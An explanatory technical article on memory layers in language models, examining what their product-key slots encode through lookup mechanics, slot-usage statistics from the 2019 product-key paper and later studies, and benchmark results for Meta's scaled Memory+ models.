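# What the slots of product-key and large-scale memory layers in language models encode

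## How a memory layer works, and what it would mean for a slot to encode something

A memory layer is a part of some language models that works as a very large lookup table. The table's entries, or slots, can number in the millions, but the model reads only a few of them for any one word of text. *Large Memory Layers with Product Keys* (Lample, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2019) showed how to search such a table quickly, and *Memory Layers at Scale* (Berges, Oğuz and colleagues, 2024) enlarged it at Meta to 64 million slots. Training fills the slots with numbers, without an engineer deciding what goes into each one. It is an open question whether a given slot holds a fact, responds to a turn of phrase, or holds a fragment that does nothing recognisable until the layer adds it to others.

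### Tokens, hidden vectors and the residual stream

Transformers, the standard architecture for language models, work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) has 50,257 of them. The model converts each input token into a list of numbers, its hidden vector (1,600 numbers long in the largest GPT-2), and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back in, so after any layer the vector is the sum of the token's initial vector and the outputs of the layers so far. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by an output matrix to get a score for each token in the vocabulary, then turns the scores into probabilities for the next token.

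Attention layers carry information from one position in the text to another. Feed-forward layers work on each position separately, and a memory layer usually takes the place of one of these. Constant terms aside, a feed-forward layer computes

$$\mathrm{FF}(x)=\sum_i f(x\cdot k_i)\,v_i$$

where $x$ is the hidden vector, the $k_i$ and $v_i$ are rows of two trained matrices, and $f$ is a function such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, treat the formula as a memory: $k_i$ is a key that responds to some inputs and not to others, and $v_i$ is the value that the layer adds to the residual stream in proportion to the response. In the 16-layer model they examined, each feed-forward layer had 4,096 such pairs, and a typical input switched on between 10% and 50% of them.

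A memory layer has much the same form as a feed-forward layer, but it has far more key-value pairs and uses a far smaller share of them at once. Researchers have studied feed-forward neurons much more closely than memory slots, so much of the evidence about slots is indirect, inferred from findings about neurons.

### The lookup

The layer first computes a query from the hidden vector, a shorter vector of 512 numbers in the 2019 design. It takes the dot product of the query with each key, which is large when the two vectors point the same way, keeps the $k$ best matches and mixes their values:

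$$\mathcal{I}=\mathcal{T}_k\big(q(x)^\top k_i\big),\qquad w=\mathrm{softmax}\big((q(x)^\top k_i)_{i\in\mathcal{I}}\big),\qquad m(x)=\sum_{i\in\mathcal{I}}w_i v_i$$

Here $\mathcal{T}_k$ gives the indices of the $k$ highest-scoring slots. Softmax exponentiates their scores and divides each result by the total, so the weights are positive and add up to one. The layer then adds the weighted sum $m(x)$ to the residual stream. In Meta's improved design, $m(x)$ first passes through a gate that depends on the input.

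Attention also uses queries, keys and values, but it computes its keys and values from each text. In a memory layer, as Berges and colleagues point out, the keys and values are trained parameters. Slot number 40,213 therefore has the same key and value whatever the model is reading, so it makes sense to ask what that slot encodes.

Softmax weights depend only on the differences between scores, so two slots that both score −5 get weights of a half each, just as they would if both scored 5. A ReLU feed-forward layer can leave all its keys unused when nothing matches, but the memory lookup always returns $k$ slots, and some of them may be there only because the remaining keys matched even worse.

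The layer also runs several lookups in parallel, called heads. The 2019 experiments mostly used four heads that each select 32 slots, for up to 128 slots per token. Each head has its own query network and keys, but all the heads share one set of values. With four heads, each value has four keys leading to it, and the design doesn't force those keys to respond to similar text. Graphcore Research's *Memory Layers at Scale*, a summary of the Meta paper, describes an improved model with three memory layers at different depths, which have separate keys but share values. A description of when the model reads a slot has to cover all of these routes or specify one.

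### Product keys

Comparing a query with a million keys for every token would be too slow, so Lample and colleagues build each key by joining two shorter vectors, which they call sub-keys and Meta's researchers call half-keys. They also split the query in two. A slot's score is the sum of its two half-keys' scores.

Suppose sets A and B each contain three half-keys, which combine to make nine slots. The first half of the query scores 0.9, 0.2 and −0.1 against set A, and the second half scores 0.5, 0.4 and −0.3 against set B.

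| | B1 (0.5) | B2 (0.4) | B3 (−0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 (0.9) | 1.4 | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| A2 (0.2) | 0.7 | 0.6 | −0.1 |
| A3 (−0.1) | 0.4 | 0.3 | −0.4 |

With $k=2$, the layer keeps the two highest-scoring half-keys from each set and adds their scores for only the four pairs they form. Slots A1B1 and A1B2 score highest, with 1.4 and 1.3. Softmax gives them weights of $e^{1.4}/(e^{1.4}+e^{1.3})\approx 0.52$ and 0.48, so the output is 0.52 times the value of A1B1 plus 0.48 times the value of A1B2.

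The shortcut always finds $k$ slots with the highest scores. If a half-key is not among the $k$ best in its set, then $k$ others in that set score at least as high, and pairing each of them with the same half-key from the other set gives $k$ slots that also score at least as high. For a table of 1,024 × 1,024 slots, Lample and colleagues estimate that the shortcut reduces computation about a thousandfold.

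Each slot has its own value, but its key is made of two halves that it shares with other slots, which makes slots harder to interpret. Both winners above share half-key A1, for example, because they are in the same row. A training step that shifts one half-key therefore shifts the keys of a whole row or column, which is 1,024 slots in the table just mentioned. A slot's key can still be very specific, just as a row and a column together pick out one square on a map. But if a slot is to respond only to Marie Curie's birthplace, that specificity has to come from two halves that are each shared with about a thousand other slots.

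### Three hypotheses about a slot

*Memory^3* (2024) summarises rival views of how ordinary neurons store information. Some work locates a fact in one neuron or a few, while other work finds many unrelated concepts packed into the same neuron, which is called superposition. These views, with one addition, give three hypotheses about slots. A slot may hold a factual association, which links a subject to an attribute regardless of wording. It may hold a surface pattern in the tokens themselves, such as a name or a fixed phrase. Or storage may be distributed, with each item spread across many slots and each slot storing parts of many items.

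For the fact that Marie Curie was born in Warsaw, the hypotheses lead to different predictions when someone rewords the fact, asks for another fact about Curie, or deletes a slot.

| If the slot holds... | Fact reworded | Same name, another fact | One slot deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| a factual association | the layer reads the same slot | the layer reads a different slot | the model loses this fact in every wording and keeps the rest |
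| a surface pattern | the layer reads the slot only where the triggering words survive | the layer reads the same slot, if the name is the trigger | predictions shift wherever the words occur, whatever the fact |
| a share of a mixture | the layer reads a partly overlapping set | the layer reads a partly overlapping set | hardly any single fact changes much, and many may change slightly |

These predictions are harder to test than they seem. Most rewordings keep the name, so a slot that responds to "Curie" will pass the rewording test just as a slot for her birthplace would. Only a prompt about another fact about Curie can distinguish the two, and the result depends on which token one examines. The model does a new lookup at every token, using a hidden vector that reflects only the text so far. At the word "Curie" in "Marie Curie was born in", the text has not yet indicated that a birthplace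 is needed. A slot read at that point might hold several facts about her and still look the same as a slot for her name. A fair comparison needs a position where the text has already established both the person and which fact about her is needed.

Deleting a slot can mean either setting its value to zero or excluding it from the lookup. In the worked example, setting the value of A1B1 to zero leaves the softmax weights unchanged, so the output shrinks to 0.48 times the value of A1B2. Excluding A1B1 from the lookup instead brings in the next-best slot, A2B1, which has a score of 0.7, and softmax now gives 0.65 to A1B2 and 0.35 to A2B1. An experimenter who finds that deleting a slot changed the answer should specify which operation was used.

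If deleting a slot changes nothing, the fact could be distributed across many slots, or it could have a spare copy in another slot or in one of the remaining feed-forward layers. *Fast-weight Product Key Memory* (2026) shows that retrieval from a mixture of slots can succeed even when some of them are wrong. Its model correctly retrieved a six-digit number from 16 slots in two layers, although some of the slots held wrong tokens. That model writes its slots while it reads a text, so the result is only an analogy for slots filled during training. Deleting slots in groups and tracking how the damage grows would be more informative than deleting them one at a time.

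The three hypotheses do not cover every possibility. In feed-forward layers, Geva and colleagues found one key that responded to text ending in "substitutes", a surface pattern, and another, in the top layer, that responded to text about television shows. A slot like the second would be readable, but it would hold a topic rather than a fact or a phrase.

### Four kinds of evidence

Benchmark gains are the weakest kind of evidence. A model with a memory layer answers more factual questions correctly than a model without one, which is compatible with every hypothesis above. The slots may store facts, or they may equally well take over routine phrases and leave the other layers more room for facts. Berges and colleagues concede that they have "only high level empirical evidence" that memory layers improve factuality. A right answer also doesn't prove that the model has stored the fact. *Fact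 Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (2024) sorts correct-looking completions by how the model arrives at them. Exact recall depended strongly on middle feed-forward layers at the last token of the subject's name, but generic language modelling did not.

Records of which slots the layer reads are more direct evidence of what a slot encodes. *MoME* (2026), which describes a context-aware memory, compares the slots chosen for the same word in the same sense and in different senses, across 670 pairs at 144 places in the model. If slot choice depended on spelling alone, sense would make no difference. Such records need a baseline, since a slot that the layer reads for nearly all text will appear in every paraphrase of every fact. They also concern only the keys, so they don't show what a slot adds once it is read.

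A stronger test is to describe what a slot responds to and check whether the description holds on text that wasn't used to write it. Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, did this for feed-forward neurons. A language model summarises the passages that activate a neuron, then uses only the summary to predict where the neuron will be active in held-out text. This check is useful because people and models tend to find a theme in any 25 sentences. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, also test whether a description matches a component's effect on the model's output. They amplify the component while the model writes, do the same for two random components, and ask a judge model which of the three sets of text fits the description.

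Interventions are the strongest kind of evidence because they show how changing a slot changes the model's behavior. A good one measures both the intended change and any side effects. The RAVEL benchmark, which Ye and colleagues also used, tests whether an edit to one attribute of an entity, such as Japan's capital, changes that attribute and leaves others, such as its continent, unchanged. Either score alone can badly mislead, since an edit that does nothing also leaves the other attributes unchanged. In a middle layer of Google's Gemma-2-2B, for example, the features of a sparse autoencoder (a separately trained network that splits a hidden vector into a few active components) scored 0.985 for leaving other attributes unchanged but 0.002 for changing the target.

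### Why a readable key does not guarantee a readable value

A slot counts as readable if one short description predicts both when the layer reads it and what it contributes. For the second half of that, the usual tool is vocabulary projection: multiply the value by the model's output matrix and see which tokens come out on top. In 2020 a blogger writing as nostalgebraist did this to whole hidden vectors in *interpreting GPT* and called it the logit lens. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, applied it to single values. Their justification is short. If a layer adds the value $v$ with weight $m$ to the hidden vector $x$, and $e_w$ is the output matrix's row for token $w$, then

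$$p(w)\propto \exp(e_w\cdot x)\cdot\exp(m\, e_w\cdot v)$$

so $e_w\cdot v$ fixes which tokens the value favours, and $m$ only fixes how strongly. One value in GPT-2 favoured "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "soda". Since people find patterns easily, the team also gave its annotators random vectors. The annotators tied 37% of the top tokens to some concept for GPT-2's real values and 16% for the random ones, so the method picks up something real, though with a fair amount of noise.

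The formula applies the output matrix directly to the hidden vector, but when a value is deep inside the model, later layers process the sum first. Those layers may use a direction that has no plain meaning in the vocabulary. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the logit lens fails to give plausible predictions for BLOOM and GPT-Neo, and attributes this to drift in how successive layers represent the same feature. In Meta's gated design, the value also passes through another matrix before it reaches the residual stream, so projecting the raw value leaves that matrix out.

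More basically, a slot's key and value can encode different things because they are separate parameters. Training adjusts the key so that the layer reads the slot when it is useful, and adjusts the value so that the sum of everything the layer adds at that moment is correct. A value may mostly correct the other values that are usually read with it. In a 2020 study, Geva and colleagues found that in at least about 68% of examples, the top token for a feed-forward layer's output was not the top token for any single value in that layer.

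They also compared each value's top-scoring token with the token that actually followed in the text that most strongly activated its key. The two almost never matched in layers 1 to 10, but the match rate rose to 3.5% in the upper layers. That is far above the 0.0004% expected by chance, and the test is strict, since only one token out of about 270,000 counts as a match. Still, nearly every key in their sample had patterns that people could recognise, and the same was clearly not true of the values.

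Sometimes a feature's input and output are both readable but differ. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a feature that responds to sentences about business and pushes the output towards war, which makes sense given phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war". A description based on only the input or only the output would be wrong about the other. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, studied sparse-autoencoder features in Gemma-2 and found that strong links to the input and strong effects on the output rarely occur together. One of their features responds to the word "primary", and its vocabulary projection lists "primary" in several spellings. When they amplified it strongly, the model mostly wrote "school", as if "primary" had just appeared, rather than repeating "primary". The projection showed what triggers the feature, which an unwary reader would have mistaken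 for its effect.

Arad and colleagues found that features had input links mainly in early layers and output effects mainly in late ones, with low scores for both in between. Memory layers tend to sit in the middle of the stack, so if slots behave like these features, vocabulary projection is least reliable in the layers where slots are usually found. Nobody has shown that slots behave this way.

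## The 2019 product-key memory: how slots are shared and used

Lample and colleagues wanted to make language models larger without making them slower, and they evaluated their memory layer against that goal. They trained on 28 billion words from about 40 million English news articles, enough text that none of their models overfitted. In the main experiments, the memory usually had 512 × 512 slots (262,144), with four heads that each read 32 of them. They scored models by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options a model has for each next token, so lower is better. With hidden vectors of 1,024 numbers, a 12-layer model scored 17.7 without a memory and 15.6 with one, while a 24-layer model without a memory scored 16.0.

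"Large Memory Layers with Product Keys" reports how many slots the model reads and how evenly it spreads its reads. The paper does not label any slot or examine what one contributes, and none of the three reviewers whose comments NeurIPS (2019) published asked about either. Any evidence about what the slots encode therefore has to be inferred from the memory's design and the usage figures.

### Four keys for every value

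Each value has four keys, one per head, which seem to respond to different text. Lample and colleagues saw "very little overlap" between the slots that two heads select for the same input, though they give no number. If a slot's four keys responded to the same kind of text, the heads would tend to select that slot for the same input, and the overlap would be larger.

Training has to fit a single value to all of these contexts. Let $w_i^{(h)}(x)$ be the weight that head $h$ gives slot $i$ at token $x$, and $g(x)$ the gradient of the model's error with respect to the layer's output. The gradient for the value is then

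$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial v_i}=\sum_x\Big(\sum_{h=1}^{4}w_i^{(h)}(x)\Big)\,g(x)$$

Each training step moves a slot's value in the direction that would have reduced the error at the tokens where any head read the slot, in proportion to the weight the head gave it. If one head reads the slot at the names of chemists and another reads it at cricket scores, the value ends up as a compromise between the two uses.

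Training also pushes the four heads towards using a slot for the same output. In a head whose output is $m_h$, the gradient for a slot's score is $w_i\,(v_i-m_h)\cdot g$, so training raises the score wherever the slot's value would do better than the head's current mix of values. Over time, the four keys could come to match contexts that differ on the surface but need the same output, such as "Marie Curie was born in" and "the capital of Poland is", which both call for "Warsaw". The slot would then have a readable value but four keys that look unrelated, and anyone who inspected only one head would describe it wrongly.

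A comparison by Lample and colleagues bears on whether sharing slots does any harm. They trained models with one head reading 64 slots, two heads reading 32 each, four reading 16 each and eight reading 8 each. All four models reached a perplexity of about 20.5 and used about 70% of their slots. Each value has one key in the one-head model and eight in the eight-head model. If serving several unrelated contexts spoiled a value, the eight-head model should have done worse, unless its extra query networks and half-keys made up the difference. If they did not, either the keys of a slot converge on compatible contexts, which would make slots easier to interpret, or a value can serve unrelated contexts with little loss of performance, which would not.

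### Shared half-keys and accidental reads

With four heads and two sets of 512 half-keys per head, 4,096 half-keys determine which queries reach each of the 262,144 slots. Slots in the same row or column share a half-key, so their scores are not independent. For any two rows and two columns of the table, and any query,

$$s(A_1B_1)+s(A_2B_2)=s(A_1B_2)+s(A_2B_1)$$

because both sides add up the same four half-key scores. Suppose a prompt needs the values of A1B1 and A2B2. Then at least one of the other two slots must score as high as the weaker of the pair, so the head reads it as well (ties aside), whether or not its value is any use.

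The same arithmetic limits which slots a head can read. If a slot's half-keys rank $r$-th and $c$-th in their sets for some query, at least $rc-1$ other slots score as high or higher. When both half-keys rank sixth or lower, at least 35 other slots come first, so a head that reads 32 slots never reaches that one. Every slot the head reads therefore has at least one half-key among the five best in its set.

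This is a reason to be cautious about records of which slots the model reads. The model will often read two slots in the same row together even if their values have nothing in common. It can also read a slot for every paraphrase of a fact as a by-product of the scores of neighbouring slots. Training can make such a slot harmless by lowering its score or by adjusting the other values to compensate. If the other values compensate, the slot's value would make sense only as part of the sum.

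That sum has up to 128 terms. If a head spreads its weight evenly, each of its 32 slots gets 1/32 of that weight, or less than 1% of the total across the four heads. A head can also put nearly all its weight on one slot. We can't tell which happens from the number of slots read.

### How many slots the model really uses

Lample and colleagues report two figures for slot use, both measured on 5,000 held-out articles. Usage is the share of slots that the model reads at least once. The other figure, KL divergence, measures how far the reads are from an even spread. If $z_i$ is slot $i$'s share of all the weight handed out and $N$ is the number of slots,

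$$\mathrm{KL}=\log N+\sum_i z_i\log z_i$$

The KL is zero when all slots are used equally. It is easier to understand as an effective number of slots, $N e^{-\mathrm{KL}}$, which is how many equally used slots would give the same KL. This formula assumes natural logarithms. The paper doesn't state the base, but it can't be 2, because one of its memories used 19.6% of its slots and had a KL of 2.04. In base 2, the effective number would be 24% of the table, which is more slots than the model used.

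Batch normalisation, which rescales the queries so that they spread over the space of keys, made a large difference in big tables. With about a million slots, it raised usage from 25.8% to 80.3% and cut the KL from 2.06 to 0.95. The effective number of slots went from about 134,000 to 406,000. The full set of runs, sorted by effective number, looks like this:

| Slots | Batch normalisation | Usage | KL | Effective slots | Perplexity |
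|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16k | no | 100% | 0.56 | 9,400 | 22.8 |
| 16k | yes | 100% | 0.56 | 9,400 | 23.0 |
| 65k | no | 99.0% | 0.69 | 33,000 | 21.7 |
| 65k | yes | 100% | 0.58 | 37,000 | 21.9 |
| 147k | no | 83.8% | 0.94 | 58,000 | 20.9 |
| 147k | yes | 99.6% | 0.65 | 77,000 | 20.7 |
| 262k | no | 64.4% | 1.20 | 79,000 | 20.5 |
| 590k | no | 38.0% | 1.70 | 108,000 | 20.0 |
| 262k | yes | 97.9% | 0.68 | 133,000 | 19.8 |
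| 1M | no | 25.8% | 2.06 | 134,000 | 19.8 |
| 590k | yes | 90.3% | 0.83 | 257,000 | 18.7 |
| 1M | yes | 80.3% | 0.95 | 406,000 | 18.0 |

Perplexity closely follows the effective number of slots, whatever the table's size. A badly used table of a million slots reaches the same perplexity as a well used table a quarter of its size. Perplexity keeps improving as more slots are used, so the slots in use aren't just copies of one another. But the same pattern would appear whether the extra slots gave the model more room for facts, phrases or finer mixtures.

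Flat keys, where each slot has its own trained vector, break the pattern. With 147,456 slots and flat keys, Lample and colleagues got a usage of 10.1% and a KL of 2.77, which works out to about 9,200 effective slots. The smallest product-key table in the list has nearly the same effective number, yet the flat-key model reached a lower perplexity, 22.1 compared with 22.8 and 23.0 for the product-key models. Perhaps a slot with its own key can specialise in a way that a slot with two shared halves cannot. The difference could also come from flat keys having far more trained parameters, so this is only a hint.

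Flat keys may also have low usage because a slot's key is trained only when the model reads that slot, so a slot that is never read stays unread. With product keys, reading other slots in the same row and column trains both halves of the unread slot's key, which may lead the model to read it. However, this also means that the key changes for reasons unrelated to the slot's value.

Later studies often found less even slot use. Goucher and Troll (2021), in *Differentiable Random Access Memory using Lattices*, trained a product-key memory of 65,536 slots in a model that fills in masked words. The model used 99.99% of the slots, but the KL divergence from uniform use was 1.57, compared with 0.58 for a table of the same size in 2019. These values correspond to about 14,000 and 37,000 effective slots. In *Fast-weight Product Key Memory*, slot use was also far from uniform, and it became concentrated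 when the team removed a training term that governs addressing.

Goucher and Troll also built a memory whose slots sit at fixed points of a geometric lattice and have no trained keys. With 262,144 slots, it too had a usage of 99.99% and a KL of 1.57. A table can therefore get good usage figures without trained keys, so high usage is not evidence that each key has learned something definite.

### Fourteen million reads per slot

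One pass through 28 billion words, at 128 slot reads per word, makes about 3.6 trillion reads, or about 14 million for each of the 262,144 slots. The true figure is somewhat higher because the tokeniser splits some words into several tokens. The model reads an average slot once every 2,048 words, which is about once every three articles in this corpus, where articles average about 700 words. A fact as specific as Marie Curie's birthplace comes up less often than that, so an average slot can't hold only one such fact.

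But this is only an average, and some slots may be far from it. Imagine a table in which a tenth of the slots are specialists that get a thousandth of the average number of reads, while the rest share the work evenly. Each specialist would still get some 14,000 reads during training, which is arguably plenty to learn from. In the 5,000 test articles, or about 3.5 million words, it would get 1.7 reads on average, so about four in five specialists would count as used. Overall usage would be 98%, and the specialists would raise the KL by only 0.1. The figures for the real table are 97.9% and 0.68. So the real table could contain 26,000 specialists, and neither figure would give them away. (It could equally well contain none.)

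In the million-slot table with batch normalisation, the test never reached 19.7% of the slots, or about 207,000. Some may be dead, meaning that no query ever reaches them. Others may be specialised slots that the model reads only rarely. A slot that the model reads once in ten million words has a 70% chance of going unread in the test, although it gets 2,800 reads in training. Perplexity can't distinguish the two cases, because a slot that goes unread in the test has no effect on the score. Telling them apart would require counting the reads for each slot over a corpus much larger than 5,000 articles.

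### Does a memory need abstract input?

Lample and colleagues also tried a memory of 262,144 slots at each position in a six-layer model. Without any memory, the model's perplexity was 23.0.

| Memory replaces the feed-forward part of | Perplexity | Usage | KL | Effective slots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| layer 1 | 21.5 | 100% | 2.23 | 28,000 |
| layer 2 | 20.7 | 100% | 0.95 | 101,000 |
| layer 3 | 20.4 | 98.3% | 0.74 | 125,000 |
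| layer 4 | 20.1 | 97.1% | 0.71 | 129,000 |
| layer 5 | 19.8 | 97.9% | 0.68 | 133,000 |
| layer 6 | 20.3 | 96.9% | 1.08 | 89,000 |

The memory worked worst at layer 1 and best at layer 5. "Large Memory Layers with Product Keys" suggests that a memory works best on features more abstract than the input tokens, and that it needs some layers above it to process its output. If the first explanation is right, it counts somewhat against the surface-pattern hypothesis, because a table of words and fixed phrases should do well near the bottom of the model, where the hidden vector is still close to the token's embedding.

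Uneven slot use is enough to account for the poor result at layer 1, which complicates this reading. The model spread its reads very unevenly there, as one would expect if slot choice follows the token, since a few tokens make up much of any text. A memory at layer 5 with a similar effective number of slots (33,000) did no better, at 21.7. The effective number of slots also accounts for the result at layer 6, where 20.3 is about what a layer-5 memory with 89,000 effective slots should score.

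Layers 2 to 4 fit the abstraction explanation better. At layer 3 the model used its slots almost as evenly as at layer 5, yet perplexity was 0.6 higher, and at layer 4 it was 0.3 higher. Something other than evenness improves with depth, but it may not be the memory. Each memory replaced a feed-forward layer, so the results also depend on how much removing that layer hurts performance. One of the NeurIPS reviewers also pointed out that the results had no error bars or other measure of variation between runs. The gap of 1.7 between layers 1 and 5 is probably too large to be chance, but the differences of 0.3 between neighbouring layers are less certain.

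Even in the worst position, the memory improved perplexity by 1.5, compared with 3.2 in the best, so nearly half of the benefit is available from input that has been through only one round of attention. Slots probably encode different things at different depths. The results are compatible with slots that mostly respond to words and short phrases at layer 1 and to something less superficial at layer 5.

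A later experiment shows that a memory low in the model can have high usage. Kim and Jung (2020), in *Large Product Key Memory for Pretrained Language Models*, put memories of the same size at layers 4 and 8 of BERT, a 12-layer model that also fills in masked words. Ordinary usage was close to 100%. They also measured top-1 usage, which counts only slots that come first in a lookup at least once. It was 84.1% at layer 8 but 2.2% at layer 4, so fewer than 6,000 of that layer's 262,144 slots ever came first.

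They then trained the model without memories, added the memories, and continued training. Top-1 usage rose to 97.4% at layer 4 and 95.7% at layer 8. The memories were in the same places as before, so depth alone can't explain the 2.2%. Kim and Jung attribute the low usage to what they call catastrophic drift. While the rest of the model changes, slots that it rarely reads keep their old values, fit the changed model less and less, and drop out of use. On this account, a memory needs stable input at least as much as abstract input. They did not try layer 1, though, so the weak result there may have a different cause.

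Drift makes slots harder to interpret because a value that dropped out of use early in training still contains whatever was useful then. Vocabulary projection might well produce a neat list of related words for it, even though the slot no longer has any real influence on the model. A sample of slots should therefore account for how often the model reads each one and with how much weight.

One also cannot restrict the sample to slots that come first. At layer 4 of the model trained from scratch, the KL for the weights was 1.99, which gives about 36,000 effective slots. Only 6,000 slots ever came first, too few to produce that spread by themselves. Even on the most generous assumptions, at least 30% of the weight must have gone to slots that never came first. Any meaning those slots have lies in what they add to others.

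### Does slot choice follow content?

Two studies from 2020 compare slot use with the input's content. *CNN with large memory layers* (Karimov, 2020), a master's thesis on image models, used a product-key memory in a network that works out a camera's position from a photograph. For each of 200 images, Karimov averaged the index numbers of the slots the network read, and the average changed with the distance the camera had travelled. So slot choice carries information about place. But if the slots are numbered row by row, as is usual, the average mainly reflects which half-keys matched, and it could change with distance even if no single slot stood for a particular place.

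In the other study, which concerns language, Kim and Jung compared the slots that ranked first for positive and for negative film reviews. The slots differed between the two sets, and differed more in their best model than in the plain one. They expected this because training a model to classify reviews gives reviews of the same class similar hidden vectors, which lead to similar slots. This doesn't show that any slot encodes approval or disapproval. Words such as "moving" and "brilliant" are more common in positive reviews, and "dull" and "mess" in negative ones, so the two sets would also use different slots if each slot responded only to a single word. Ruling that out would require reviews that use the same words to express opposite opinions, such as "not dull, just brilliant" and "not brilliant, just dull".

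Kim and Jung write that a slot in such a memory has no "explicit meaning", in contrast to memories whose designers assign each slot to a named entity or fact. This describes how people build these memories and leaves open what the slots store after training.

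## Meta's scaled memory layers: what better factual recall says about slots

Lample and colleagues judged their memory by perplexity alone. At Meta, Berges and colleagues also tested their models on factual questions, and the models with memory layers got many more of them right. These scores don't show that the slots hold facts, and one change Meta made to the design makes it harder to tell what any single slot holds.

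### One pool of values, three sets of keys

Meta's basic model, called Memory, has about a million slots in place of the feed-forward layer in the middle of the transformer. The improved version, Memory+, has three memory layers spaced several layers apart, all drawing on one pool. Each memory layer has four heads that select 32 slots each, so a Memory+ model reads up to 384 slots per token. The largest pool has 8,192 × 8,192 slots, or 67 million, and each value is 2,048 numbers long, which makes 137 billion trained numbers in all. (Meta's figures of 64 million and 128 billion are the same quantities counted in powers of two.)

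Berges and colleagues write that the layers share "memory parameters", which could include the keys. According to Graphcore Research's summary, the layers share only the values. We can check this using the parameter counts in Meta's results. In the model with 1.3 billion base parameters, a half-key has 512 numbers. If each head has its own two sets of half-keys, as in the 2019 design, the keys for $N$ slots take $4{,}096\sqrt{N}$ numbers per layer. Going from 4 million to 16 million slots should then add 8.4 million numbers per layer, and going from 16 million to 64 million should add 16.8 million. Excluding the values, the published totals grow by about 25 million and 51 million, three times as much in both cases, which is what three separate sets of keys would need.

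The step from 1 million to 4 million slots doesn't fit, because it leaves only 3.5 million numbers, which is closer to a single set. However, Meta's table lists the same total for the one-layer and three-layer models with a million slots, so that total may be unreliable.

With separate keys, each value in Memory+ has twelve keys, compared with four in the 2019 memory, and the twelve respond to input from three depths.

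The larger pool makes narrow slots more plausible than they were in 2019, but the model still reads the average slot too often for it to hold only Marie Curie's birthplace. With 67 million slots and 384 reads per token, the model reads each slot on average once every 175,000 tokens, about the length of a long novel. Berges and colleagues report that slot use starts out heavily skewed and evens out during training, but they give no figure for how uneven it remains.

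### The scores

All the models with 1.3 billion base parameters were trained on a trillion tokens. NaturalQuestions and TriviaQA contain questions with short factual answers, and HotpotQA contains questions that require more than one fact. PIQA tests physical common sense with two options per question, so guessing scores 50 on average. PEER and the mixture-of-experts model are alternative ways of adding parameters, explained below.

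| Model | Total parameters | NaturalQuestions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | PIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 1.3bn | 7.76 | 32.64 | 13.92 | 72.74 |
| Mixture of experts | 3.5bn | 8.14 | 31.46 | 15.15 | 73.72 |
| PEER | 3.6bn | 12.33 | 42.46 | 15.39 | 73.34 |
| Memory, 1M slots | 3.4bn | 9.83 | 39.47 | 15.46 | 72.29 |
| Memory+, 1M slots | 3.4bn | 13.68 | 42.89 | 16.72 | 75.35 |
| Memory+, 4M slots | 9.8bn | 14.43 | 51.18 | 18.59 | 75.03 |
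| Memory+, 16M slots | 35.6bn | 20.14 | 58.67 | 20.65 | 76.39 |
| Memory+, 64M slots | 138.7bn | 20.78 | 62.14 | 20.47 | 77.31 |
| Llama 2 7B | 7bn | 25.10 | 64.00 | 25.00 | 78.40 |

With 64 million slots, the model nearly doubles its score on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, and comes close to Llama 2 7B, a dense Meta model that took ten times as much computation to train.

The team also built a model with 8 billion base parameters and 16 million slots. The gains are smaller there:

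| Benchmark | No memory, 1tn tokens | Memory+, 1tn tokens | Change at 1tn | Change at 200bn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 63.62 | 68.15 | +4.5 | +5.9 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 59.68 | 63.04 | +3.4 | +8.8 |
| HumanEval (coding) | 29.88 | 31.71 | +1.8 | +1.8 |
| NaturalQuestions | 25.24 | 27.06 | +1.8 | +0.8 |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 58.90 | 60.29 | +1.4 | +0.3 |
| HotpotQA | 25.26 | 26.06 | +0.8 | +1.3 |
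| OpenBookQA (school science) | 34.20 | 34.40 | +0.2 | −0.6 |
| PIQA | 80.52 | 79.82 | −0.7 | +1.1 |
| MBPP (coding) | 44.20 | 42.20 | −2.0 | −1.4 |

Memory layers have mixed results on coding, although Berges and colleagues write in their introduction that they significantly improve it and name both coding benchmarks. The gain on HumanEval amounts to only three more problems solved out of 164, and MBPP gets worse at both stages of training. The team also suggests that memory helps models learn facts faster, because the gains are larger early in training. That pattern holds for TriviaQA and MMLU, but on NaturalQuestions the gain more than doubles between 200 billion and one trillion tokens.

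Adding the same number of slots raises the TriviaQA score by 26 points for the smaller base model and 4.5 for the larger one. The larger model also had a better data mix, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size, but its gain is probably smaller because it already stores many of these facts in its ordinary layers. If so, a right answer from a Memory+ model could easily come from those layers instead of its slots.

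### How specific to facts is the gain?

The memory nearly doubles the small model's TriviaQA score and adds 4.6 points on PIQA, but these gains aren't directly comparable because even a weak model does well on PIQA. One way to compare them is by how much of the gap between the small dense model and Llama 2 7B the memory closes. With 64 million slots, it closes 94% of the gap on TriviaQA, 81% on PIQA, 75% on NaturalQuestions, 67% on OpenBookQA and 59% on HotpotQA. PIQA falls between the two factual benchmarks, TriviaQA and NaturalQuestions. By this measure, the memory makes the small model resemble a larger one fairly generally, with TriviaQA somewhat ahead of the rest.

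This comparison is rough because Llama 2 7B trained on twice as many tokens and noise could considerably affect a 5.7-point gap on PIQA. The results at 8 billion parameters suggest the opposite, with a clear gain on TriviaQA and none on PIQA after a trillion tokens.

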